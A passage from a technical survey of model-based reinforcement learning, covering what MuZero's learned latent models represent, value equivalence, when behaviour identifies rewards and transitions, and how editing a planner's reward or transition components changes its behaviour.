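| Policy p | How often the search tried each action | The same |
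| Internal state | None | None |

In Atari games, the value is less firmly grounded than the reward. The value target includes the search's own value estimate from ten steps ahead, and with a discount factor of 0.997 that estimate has a weight of 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, so real rewards correct errors in the values only gradually. In board games, the value target is the actual result of the game. Because these games give no reward before the end, Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss, so only the Atari version has a supervised reward.

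The MuZero paper describes the internal state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and presents this as an advantage, because the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches using the real rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its search matched a search using the real rules even when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. This is good evidence that the learned dynamics support planning in Go. MuZero also set a record on Atari, but the evidence there is weaker. Its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well even when it followed its policy output with hardly any search.

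### What observed rewards settle

The two-state world from an earlier section shows what a reward loss adds. Training on action values can't distinguish the true model, in which moving from A to B costs 0.2, from the frozen one, in which the same move pays 0.4 and changes nothing. A reward loss can do so after a single recorded move. It also rules out the shaped version, in which the move pays 0.3, and any change to the sign or scale of the rewards. (In Atari games the network stores rewards on a compressed scale, where 100 becomes about 9.15. The designers fixed the formula, so anyone can convert the numbers back.)

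The internal states remain free. Suppose the encoder turns A into the number 0 and B into 1. The dynamics function could use these same numbers for imagined states, but it could also use 10 for an imagined A and 11 for an imagined B:

| Internal state | "Stay" leads to | "Move" leads to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A, observed) | 10 | 11 | 0.8 |
| 1 (B, observed) | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 (A, imagined) | 10 | 11 | 0.8 |
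| 11 (B, imagined) | 11 | 10 | 2 |

If the network gives 10 the same outputs as 0, and 11 the same outputs as 1, every reward, value and policy is correct at any depth. This goes further than the re-coding described earlier, in which one invertible map changes all the internal states consistently. Here each real state has two codes, and the encoder never produces 10 or 11, so a researcher could not identify state 11 by looking for an observation with that code.

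The codes could also include the number of steps taken, with 10 and 11 after one step, 20 and 21 after two, and so on. Since the loss covers only five steps, the sixth could lead to any code without affecting the training loss.

The network can also map different real states to the same internal state. If two screens differ only in their background, and the same rewards, values and policies follow from both, one internal state is enough to represent them.

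The reward loss therefore makes the predicted reward correct for the actions and internal states that occur in training, but it doesn't determine what those states represent. It also doesn't constrain the predicted reward for actions that MuZero never tried.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a theory of how much a model can get wrong without affecting the plan. They use the Bellman update for a fixed policy π, which averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the best one:

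new v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')].

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose an action always leads to the second of three states, but a model predicts the first or the third with equal probability. For a function with values 0, 1 and 2 in the three states, the expected next value is 1 in both the environment and the model. For a function with values 0, 1 and 4, it is 1 in the environment but 2 in the model. The model is therefore value equivalent to the environment for the first function but not for the second.

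Each added policy or function can therefore exclude some wrong models. For a world with |S| states, |A| actions and a known reward, Grimm and colleagues prove that the transition models value equivalent to the true one form a set of dimension at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk),

where m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. The dimension is the number of values one could still choose freely. Functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The same goes for policies, except that the weights may differ from state to state, so there can be at most |A| independent policies. "Always take action 1", "always take action 2" and so on form a complete set.

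With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 lists of next-state probabilities. Each list has nine free numbers because its ten entries add up to 1, so there are 360 free numbers in total.

| Independent policies m | Independent functions k | Upper bound on the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 |

A dimension of 0 means that only the true transition model is left. The last row shows that one policy can't determine the transitions, no matter how many functions the test includes, because it provides too little information about the actions it doesn't choose.

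The bound is somewhat loose because it doesn't account for probabilities having to add up to 1. With four policies and five functions, accounting for this lowers the bound from 200 to 160, unless some weighted sum of the five functions is constant.

Knowing the reward makes a large difference. If it is unknown, any transition probabilities can give the correct update for one function, because the reward can be set to compensate, as it does in the frozen model, so all 360 dimensions remain free. MuZero's reward loss makes the known-reward assumption roughly true in Atari games, at least for actions that occur often in the data.

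### Why ignore part of the world?

Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as useful. Suppose a game has 10 positions and 100 backgrounds, and the background affects neither the rewards nor the movement between positions. With four actions, a transition table for all 1,000 combinations of position and background has 1,000 × 999 × 4 free parameters, or almost 4 million. A table for the positions alone has 360 and supports equally good plans. A model that must predict everything may use most of its capacity on the backgrounds.

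Their experiments tested this on a grid with four rooms, a ball-catching game and CartPole. They collected data with random actions, learned the reward in the usual way and limited the complexity of the transition model. Some models learned to predict the next state as accurately as possible, while others learned to give correct Bellman updates for a chosen set of functions. Planning with the second kind produced better policies in nearly all the comparisons, often by a wide margin, and the advantage was greatest when the complexity limits were strict. The reward had its own loss throughout, so these results don't show that a model can safely learn the reward and transitions from values alone.

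*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement further. A properly value-equivalent model only has to give each policy in the set its true value function. Ordinary value equivalence can also include functions that aren't any policy's value function. If two rooms differ only in their wallpaper, every policy has the same value in both, but a function that is 0 in one room and 1 in the other would still force the model to distinguish them.

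Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is best in any of these models is also best in the real environment. In one model of the four-room grid, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, yet every policy had the same value as in the real grid.

Even correct values for every policy don't always fix the rewards. Suppose a step pays 0 and leads to state X, where every action pays 1 and leads to Z. In state Y, every action also leads to Z but pays 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a model could send the agent to Y instead of X and charge 0.9 for the step:

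true value = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 V(Z)) = 0.9 + 0.81 V(Z)

model's value = −0.9 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 V(Z)) = 0.9 + 0.81 V(Z).

The two agree for every policy, so a model with this false reward still satisfies proper value equivalence. MuZero's reward loss would penalize the false reward. But if Y gave a reward of 1, like X, the model could send the agent to Y without a false reward, and the reward loss would not detect the error.

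The guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, such policies. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that a low MuZero loss guarantees a small error for only one policy, the one that collected the data. Adding a loss for the values of earlier policies slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games. This is some evidence that a wider range of policies helps, though the range is still far smaller than the guarantee requires.

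### Imagined states in a different region

Something similar to the double codes in the two-state example occurs in trained networks. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small versions of MuZero on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The internal state had only four numbers, so they could project it into three dimensions to view it.

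The encoder had learned a recognizable map of the car's position and speed, although no loss term required it. The map was distorted so that states with similar values lay close together and states far apart in time lay far apart. This suggests that an encoder can learn a good deal about the real state from rewards and values.

The researchers then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and using the dynamics function to predict the later states from the same actions. The predicted path lay in a completely different region from the encoded one, although the two should coincide if each state has one code. The researchers saw this repeatedly in other runs, and they point out that no term in the loss keeps the two paths together.

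MuZero restricts the codes slightly by rescaling every internal state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. This prevents the network from multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant or adding a constant to them, but two sets of codes can still differ in many other ways.

The mismatch did not prevent planning. In another test, the agents saw the real car only once every few steps and relied on imagined states in between. All of them still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, even though training had unrolled the model for only three steps. An agent can therefore use imagined states that are very different from encoded observations, as long as its output functions produce correct outputs from both.

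De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses. A consistency loss pulled each imagined state towards the encoding of the observation that actually followed, and a decoder loss trained the network to reconstruct that observation from the imagined state. Both brought the paths closer together and sped up learning on MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but all versions reached the same final performance. Neither loss gave a clear benefit on CartPole, which has a reward at every step. In a single run, an agent trained with the consistency loss solved MountainCar with as few as one observation every 200 steps.

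Only the decoder loss compares an imagined state with something outside the network. The consistency loss, like the similar penalty in TreeQN, grounds the state only weakly. It can make imagined states use the same codes as encoded observations, but it doesn't determine what those codes mean.

### Predicted rewards for unfamiliar actions

Supervision doesn't guarantee accurate rewards everywhere. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave the model a sequence of actions, summed its discounted reward predictions, and compared the total with what the same actions earned in the real game. They call the difference a value error, but the calculation leaves out the model's value output, so it tests the supervised reward predictions on imagined states.

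For the policy that collected the data, the errors were close to zero over one or two steps and grew as the sequence got longer, even within the training horizon (10 steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout).

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The researchers also used models saved during training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies, which are the ones a planner would need to discover. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few to reveal much difference in reward.

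To see how this affects planning, the researchers removed the two outputs that normally guide the search, replacing the policy output with equal probabilities for all actions and the value output with random play inside the model. They ran the same searches with the real game in place of the model for comparison.

| Game | Unguided search with the learned model | Learned model guided by the policy output |
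|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Worked to some extent, far worse than with the real game | Better than the policy output alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy output alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy output alone |

This is a hard test because the random play could last up to 128 steps, while the model was trained on sequences of 10. Ordinary MuZero uses its value output after far fewer steps. But searches that used the real game did better under the same conditions, so errors in the model must explain much of the failure.

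The policy output helps partly by steering the search towards familiar actions. In CartPole, the sequences the search explored had smaller reward errors with this guidance than without it. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly gives MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies, and contributes less as a simulator for finding new behavior. Their results support this for three fairly simple environments, but the long searches in Go suggest that the model can contribute more in some games.

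### Decoding imagined positions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns internal states back into pictures. They used 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and added a consistency loss in the three Atari games. The decoder and consistency losses also shape the internal states, so the pictures may be clearer than an ordinary MuZero's states would allow.

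In the board games, decoded positions were accurate after a few imagined moves and blurry after 20. Decoded Atari screens got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from a freshly encoded screen. The internal state may still contain the ball, because the ball covers only a few pixels and leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

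The researchers also decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree. Some came from impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and their decoded images were blurred. In one branch, Black had already won, but the search continued and White also completed a row of five. The predicted value still favored Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game ended, even though these states correspond to no legal position. Training encourages this because MuZero treats the end of a game as a state that continues with the same result.

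Guei and colleagues suggest that inaccurate states did so little harm because the search averages the values of many states. In Go, the errors went in both directions, so averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single values. Averaging didn't help in Pong, where the errors tended to go in one direction but stayed within limits. Such errors matter less if they affect all actions equally. Scores still fell in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man when the search ran thousands of simulations per move, while more simulations kept helping in Go and Gomoku.

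Supervised rewards also had a problem in Pong. Reward and value errors rose sharply at regular intervals because the model's predictions didn't line up in time with the points. Predicting a reward of 1 one step late changes the discounted total only from 1 to 0.997, so the overall value can be nearly right even when the reward is predicted at the wrong step.

The decoder had little effect on how well MuZero played:

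| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (average score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (average score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (average score) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The 89-point lead in Go corresponds to winning about 62% of games against the version without a decoder. But the rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 when the researchers varied the weights of the extra losses, with no clear trend, so the differences in the table may be mostly due to chance.

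This result helps to separate non-identifiability from compensation. In QMDP-net's successors, planners with grounded components performed much worse than jointly trained ones, because false components made up for the planner's limitations. Here, tying the internal states to real observations reduced playing strength little, if at all. Ordinary MuZero's states therefore probably differ from real positions mainly because the loss doesn't require them to match, and less because the differences improve play. Comparing final losses over several training runs would test this better than comparing playing strength.

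### Latent models since 2025

Many newer world models also plan in internal, or latent, states, but learn them from more than rewards and values. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a common design with an encoder, a memory of past observations, a latent dynamics model and a decoder that reconstructs observations. The model is meant to learn how the world responds to actions separately from any one task, so that an agent can reuse it with a new goal. MuZero's model is less reusable because its loss lets the network discard anything that doesn't affect the rewards, values or policies of the current game.

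Under the conditions in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, adding a loss on the next internal state determines the internal states up to a rotation or reflection, whereas MuZero's own loss leaves far more possibilities open. Predicting several steps ahead, which an earlier section gave as the remedy for coordinate misalignment, would not help in the two-state example with double codes, because the output functions can decode both sets of codes equally well.

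The original MuZero predicts a single next state for each action, even when the game is random and could continue in several ways. Like the model that Voelcker and colleagues analyzed in 2025, which wrongly predicts one outcome with certainty, it can output a state of average value that never occurs in the game. A reward loss alone doesn't prevent this, because such a state can still yield the correct average reward.

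## What varied tasks and environments can identify

An observer who sees only an agent's behavior doesn't see its rewards, whereas MuZero receives them when it trains on Atari games. Even if the observer knows the transitions and discount factor, behavior in one environment leaves one free number per state in the reward, as an earlier section showed. Watching the same agent in a second environment can remove nearly all of that freedom if the observer knows how both environments work. A planner trained end to end starts without this knowledge because it learns the transitions along with the reward.

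### One reward in two environments

Changing the environment changes what follows an action but not its immediate reward, so comparing behavior in two environments can separate the reward from the value of what comes after. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses at random but favors better actions, its behavior determines the reward up to a constant when it pursues the same reward under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

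To see how, suppose A and B in the two-state world are rooms with a door between them. "Move" takes the agent to the other room if the door is open and leaves it where it is if the door is locked. In both cases the agent gets 0 for choosing "stay" in A, 1 for choosing "stay" in B and −0.2 for choosing "move" in either room. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over the actions.

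The table compares this reward with the shaped version from the earlier section, which gives 0 for staying in A, 0.3 for moving from A, 0.5 for staying in B and −1.2 for moving from B.

| Probability of "move" | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open door, in A | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Open door, in B | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Locked door, in A | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| Locked door, in B | 23.1% | 15.4% |

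The two rewards produce the same behavior when the door is open but different behavior when it is locked, because the shaping bonus for reaching B was calculated for a move that no longer leads there.

An observer can now work out the true reward. Behind a locked door both actions have the same consequences, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities is simply the difference between their rewards. For moving compared with staying, it is −0.2 in A and −1.2 in B. With the door open, the same log ratio in A is 0.192. It equals −0.2 + 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)), so V(B) − V(A) is 0.783. Since V(s) = R(s,stay) + 0.5 V(s) − log π(stay|s), staying in B must pay more than staying in A by

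0.5 × 0.783 + log 0.831 − log 0.452 = 1.00.

That gives all four rewards, apart from a constant that no behavior could reveal.

A false reward is consistent with behavior in two environments only if the true reward can be transformed into it by one potential in the first environment and by another in the second. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for this. The test uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side for each action and stacking the results for all actions. With n states, behavior determines the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the two rooms, the rank is 3, as required.

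The condition often holds. With random transitions, 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 trials. The condition also held on a 10×10 grid where moves went to a random neighboring cell 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. On the same grid, changing only the discount factor was enough. That works when the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead, so it would work with the door open but not with it locked.

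Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated behavior can become large errors in the inferred reward, even when the equations have a unique solution.

### One environment with a deadline

A known deadline can substitute for a second environment. On the last step before the deadline, the agent chooses by immediate reward alone because nothing follows, as it does behind the locked door. Its choices one step earlier then show how much more it values being in B than in A.

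Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when behavior identifies the reward in deterministic problems. They treat each state-action pair as a point in a graph and assume that every point can eventually lead to every other. If the deadline is far enough away, behavior determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the graph's loops have no common divisor above 1.

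Suppose every action switches rooms. All loops then have even length, and all routes of a given length from A visit each room the same number of times, so behavior can't show whether one room has a higher reward. Adding a single option to stay put removes this ambiguity. Kim and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze should let it stay in place.

The result can fail in random environments. If every action leads to a random state, an extra reward of 10 for being in one particular state does not change the agent's behavior. Cao and colleagues extended the theorem to random environments, but they require every state to have at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

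The reward also has to stay the same from step to step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes problems that last a fixed number of steps and in which the reward can change at each step, including problems with continuous states. In these problems, the reward is again identifiable only up to shaping and changes in situations that almost never arise.

### What more environments can't show

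Suppose an agent's reward includes 5 for every rainy day. It can't influence the weather, so the bonus changes none of its choices, in any climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. Prices, demand and wind often evolve this way.

A reward that is not fully identified may still be enough to plan in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid where wind pushed the agent in a random direction. Observing experts under different wind distributions narrowed down the reward up to the fourth expert, and further experts added nothing. The reward was still not identified, yet a policy trained on it was optimal under a new wind distribution. They prove that a reward inferred from some environments is guaranteed to work in a new one if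 and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the reward further. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms that choose which environments to collect demonstrations in, aiming for a reward that transfers with as few demonstrations as possible.

Knowing something about the form of the reward can also help. In a 400-state model of a firm's investments, where productivity changed regardless of what the firm did, the rank was 552, below the required 799. But when the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), two environments determined it exactly, with no undetermined constant.

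Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. With known transitions and discounting, this assumption determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor still fits the observed behavior perfectly but may make wrong predictions for a changed environment.

### Which reward changes each kind of data misses

Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by the reward changes that each leaves undetected. A source is good enough for a purpose if all of those changes are harmless for that purpose. Anything computed from the data leaves at least the same changes undetected. For example, action probabilities computed from action values can't reveal a reward change that leaves all the action values the same.

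Two of these changes came up earlier: shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. The following table shows which data can be used to detect these changes, based on their definitions.

| Data | Shaping | Reward moved between outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities in one environment | Missed | Missed |
| Action values | Detected | Missed |
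| Comparisons of endless trajectories from one starting state | Missed | Detected |
| Comparisons of short trajectories with different endings | Detected | Detected |

The last two rows assume that the size of the differences can be inferred from the comparisons, for instance because people pick the better trajectory more consistently when the gap is wide. As an earlier section showed, shaping changes a trajectory's total reward only through its first and last states. Endless trajectories have no last state, so shaping changes the totals of all trajectories from the same starting state equally, and comparing them can't reveal it. Comparing short trajectories that end in different states can, because shaping can change their totals by different amounts.

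Comparing recorded trajectories also helps when a planner is still learning its transitions, because the total reward of a recorded trajectory depends on the rewards along it and the discount factor, but not on the transition model. A loss on these comparisons therefore constrains the reward component directly, and an error in the transition model can't compensate for an error in the reward.

### When the planner learns the transitions too

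The theorems about behavior in two environments assume known transitions. Rolland and colleagues relax this assumption slightly. If the estimated transition matrices are off by at most ε, a researcher can still confirm the rank condition by checking that a certain measure of the stack's distance from a lower rank exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. This helps when the transitions were estimated from separate records, but not when the planner learns them from the same behavior used to infer the reward.

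Suppose a planner learns one reward for both rooms but a separate transition model for each position of the door. Rewards of 0 and −0.1 in A and 0.9 and −0.4 in B then fit all four observed probabilities in the first table. With the door open, these rewards are a shaped version of the true reward and fit the data only with the true transitions. With the door locked, they fit only with a false model in which "move" does nothing and "stay" switches rooms about 27% of the time. Adding environments increases the number of unknowns faster than the number of observations, because each one here adds four transition probabilities to learn but only two observed probabilities.

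Sharing the transition model across tasks doesn't help identify it if each task has its own unrestricted reward. For any wrong transition model P, setting R' = Q − γPV in each task gives a reward that reproduces that task's action values. Shah and colleagues' grids had a similar structure, with one planner shared across grids and a separate reward for each, but those rewards were less able to compensate in this way because they had only one number per cell.

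When the tasks share both the reward and the transitions, and differ only in a known discount factor, values can identify both. In the original two-state world, the action values for γ = 0 are the rewards themselves, so moving from A pays −0.2. For γ = 0.5 that move is worth 0.8, and the two states are worth 0.8 and 2. If the move reaches B with probability p, then

0.8 = −0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1.2p),

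so p = 1. The frozen model no longer fits. Larger worlds need more discount factors, and two states with equal values under all of them remain interchangeable. The predictron's pool experiment did use five discount factors, but the network had separate internal rewards and discounts for each, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

If the rewards are known and the tasks provide enough different value functions, the transitions can also be identified, by the dimension count in the section on MuZero.

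All of these results can fail if the encoder's input reveals the environment, because the network can then violate the theorem's requirement that both environments have the same reward. For example, if the input shows whether the door is locked, the encoder can output the true reward when it is locked and the shaped reward when it is open. The planner then reproduces all the observed behavior even with correct transitions.

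Environments can share weights without sharing a model, because MuZero-style internal states can use different codes for the same room, as in the earlier example with states 0, 1, 10 and 11. If the encoder uses 0 and 1 when the door is open and 10 and 11 when it is locked, a single large transition network can apply different rules to each pair.

Cao and colleagues' theorem needs transitions that vary while the reward stays fixed. A value iteration network has almost the reverse structure, because it can change only its reward map from maze to maze, although the real transitions differ. DT-VIN can change its transitions as well, but it can still represent a wall in either component. If the reward component received only the goal as input and the transition component only the walls, the network would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

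### Recovering transitions from competence at many goals

Goals and behavior can also identify the transitions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of an agent competent at enough goals approximately determines the transition probabilities.

They assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions and behaves deterministically. It accepts goals such as "reach B, then return to A", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability P is then at most

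√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The slippery corridor from the first section, where moving right from A succeeds 80% of the time, shows how the recovery works. The agent first chooses between two actions. With one, it wins if at most k of its next 50 attempts to move right from A succeed. With the other, it wins if more than k succeed. The chance of "at most k" is 42% at k = 39 and 56% at k = 40, so an optimal agent changes its first action at k = 40, and 40/50 recovers the probability of 0.8. This goal has depth 101, because each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the initial choice as one. For δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.06.

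How much an agent's behaviour reveals about transition probabilities depends as much on the goals it is given as on how well it achieves them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals concerning the very next state need not reveal anything about these probabilities. A planner trained to reach one kind of goal, such as a marked cell in a maze, may never face the comparisons used in the proof that the probabilities can be recovered.

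The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

Requiring competence at every goal is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an agent that chooses only by the current state and goal, and isn't optimal, will break any fixed limit on δ below 1 at some depth. They instead bound the error for one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone:

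(1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)) / (1 − 2δ), for δ below 0.5.

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.026. The certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it checks whether an agent has learned a transition probability that the tester already knows.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act randomly and can't fully see the state, again for δ below 0.5. The goals still have to refer to the real states. If they refer to observations instead, and all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. This limits how far the theorem applies to planners whose goals are given as images.

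These theorems concern the agent's behavior, not any component labeled "transition model". Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not how the agent uses it. For example, if a value iteration network could handle the required goals, querying its policy would reveal the walls, even though its transition filters would still represent open ground.

The recovered model could even contradict the planner's transition component. In the section on QMDP-net, a jointly trained robot's transition component put the chance of a failed move at 55% instead of the true 40%. If a robot like this were competent at the necessary goals, its choices would imply a chance near 40%.

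Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own beliefs, assuming that its behavior is nearly optimal according to its internal model. That assumption is doubtful for this kind of planner, because the 55% figure improves its behavior only by offsetting a flaw in how it plans.

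## What happens when one component is read, edited or replaced

An inaccurate reward, value or transition component does no harm as long as the planner runs as it did in training. It causes problems when someone assumes the component represents what its label says and then edits it or moves it to another system.

### The same edit in two equivalent planners

In the two-state world from an earlier section, the true model gives the same four action values as the frozen model, in which no action changes the state. Suppose an engineer wants the agent to stop seeking B and changes the reward for staying there from 1 to 0 in both planners.

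| State and action | Q in both, before | True model, after | Frozen model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, move | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, move | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

In the true model the edit works. B no longer offers enough reward to offset the penalty for moving, so the agent stays in A. The frozen planner still chooses "move" in A because the engineer didn't change the reward of 0.4 for that action. In the real environment, this takes the agent to B, where it stays. To get the intended behavior from the frozen planner, the engineer could also set both rewards for moving to −0.2, but would need to know the true transitions to work that out.

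Value iteration networks have the same problem with walls. In the earlier example with a 10-move detour, setting the wall penalty to 0 raises the planner's value for walking into the wall to 8.1, compared with 3.49 for the detour, so the agent would push against the wall indefinitely.

Replacing a false component with an accurate one can also make the agent worse. Suppose the true reward for moving is −1.2 instead of −0.2. Reaching B is worth only 1 after discounting, so the agent should stay in A, and it does with either planner. The frozen planner's reward for moving from A is now −0.2, which already includes the benefit of reaching B. If the engineer installs the true transition model and keeps this reward, the planner counts that benefit twice. It values moving at −0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent moves, even though the true value of moving is −1.2 + 1 = −0.2.

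The econirl documentation warns that even rewards learned with correct transitions can fail when the transitions change. In the locked-door example from the previous section, an agent that plans with the shaped rewards and a correct transition model pushes at the door forever because each push earns 0.3, whereas it would stay still if it planned with the true rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more extreme result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average in the new one. For example, suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time and has a true reward of 1. A reward of −21 for success and 89 for failure also averages 1. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, that average falls to −10. Such numbers are consistent with the data, though training is unlikely to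 find them.

### Which edits have predictable effects

Economists face a similar problem when they use people's past choices to predict the effect of a new tax or subsidy. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when those choices are enough to determine the prediction, assuming the researcher knows the transitions, the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on each choice. The prediction is identified if every reward function that fits the choices leads to the same one, even though the reward is not identified.

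To find the condition, pick one action J and choose its rewards freely. The observed choices then determine the rewards of every other action a:

R_a = M_a R_J + b_a, with M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

R_a lists the rewards for action a in each state, P_a is the matrix of its transition probabilities, and b_a depends on the transitions and the observed choice probabilities. Suppose an edit multiplies each list R_a by a matrix H_a and adds fixed amounts. If it also changes the transitions, M_a becomes M'_a. The effect on behavior is identified exactly when

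H_a M_a = M'_a H_J for every action a other than J.

In the two-state world, with "stay" as J, the matrix M for "move" has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). If the engineer subtracts 1 from the reward for staying in B, each H is the identity matrix and the transitions don't change, so the condition holds. If the engineer sets that reward to 0, the second column on the right-hand side becomes zero and the condition fails.

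Under the true rewards, subtracting 1 from the reward for staying in B is the same as setting it to 0, because that reward is 1. Under the shaped rewards it is 0.5, so the two edits differ. Subtracting 1 makes moving from A to B worth −0.2, and the agent stays in A as intended. Setting the reward to 0 leaves moving worth 0.3 and staying in A worth 0.15, so the agent still goes to B. An engineer who trusts the transition model but not the rewards should therefore add or subtract fixed amounts instead of overwriting rewards. This doesn't help with the frozen planner, whose transitions are wrong.

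Only a few changes to the rewards have identified effects regardless of the transitions. One can add amounts fixed in advance, multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each. The effect of removing an action is also identified if the remaining actions and states stay the same. The effect of new transitions is usually not identified.

Changing a reward by a percentage is risky because the result depends on where zero is. The shaped rewards turn the penalty for moving from A into a bonus of 0.3, so doubling this supposed penalty makes the planner favor moving more strongly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe the same mistake in models of firms that enter and leave a market. If a researcher wrongly assumes that a closing firm gets nothing for its equipment, the estimated cost of entry must be low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. The model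 may then predict the wrong direction for the effect of a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage.

A model of US farmland set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, which land resale prices contradicted. The original model and a corrected one predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but predicted opposite responses to a fertilizer tax. A model can therefore be reliable for one question and misleading for another, although its fit to past choices is the same in both cases.

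Correct restrictions on the form of the rewards can make more predictions identifiable. Where restrictions are doubtful, researchers can calculate the range of outcomes that the data allow, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They reexamined a study of export subsidies that had ranked subsidies for entry costs last. The ranking held under weaker assumptions, but only if what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in every state. Without that assumption, subsidies for entry costs could rank ahead of the others. Engineers could similarly apply an edit to every reward map and transition model they can find that fits a planner's training data, then report the range of resulting behavior.

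### Running more updates than in training

The number of Bellman updates is also something one can change after training. Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-net with 90 updates on random 30×30 grids, then ran it on maps of real buildings with more updates and the same weights. These are the percentages of trials in which the robot reached the goal:

| Map | 90 updates | 180 updates | 450 updates | QMDP, true model |
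|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel lab, 100×101 | 40.8% | 83.4% | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Freiburg, 139×57 | 55.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 88.4% |
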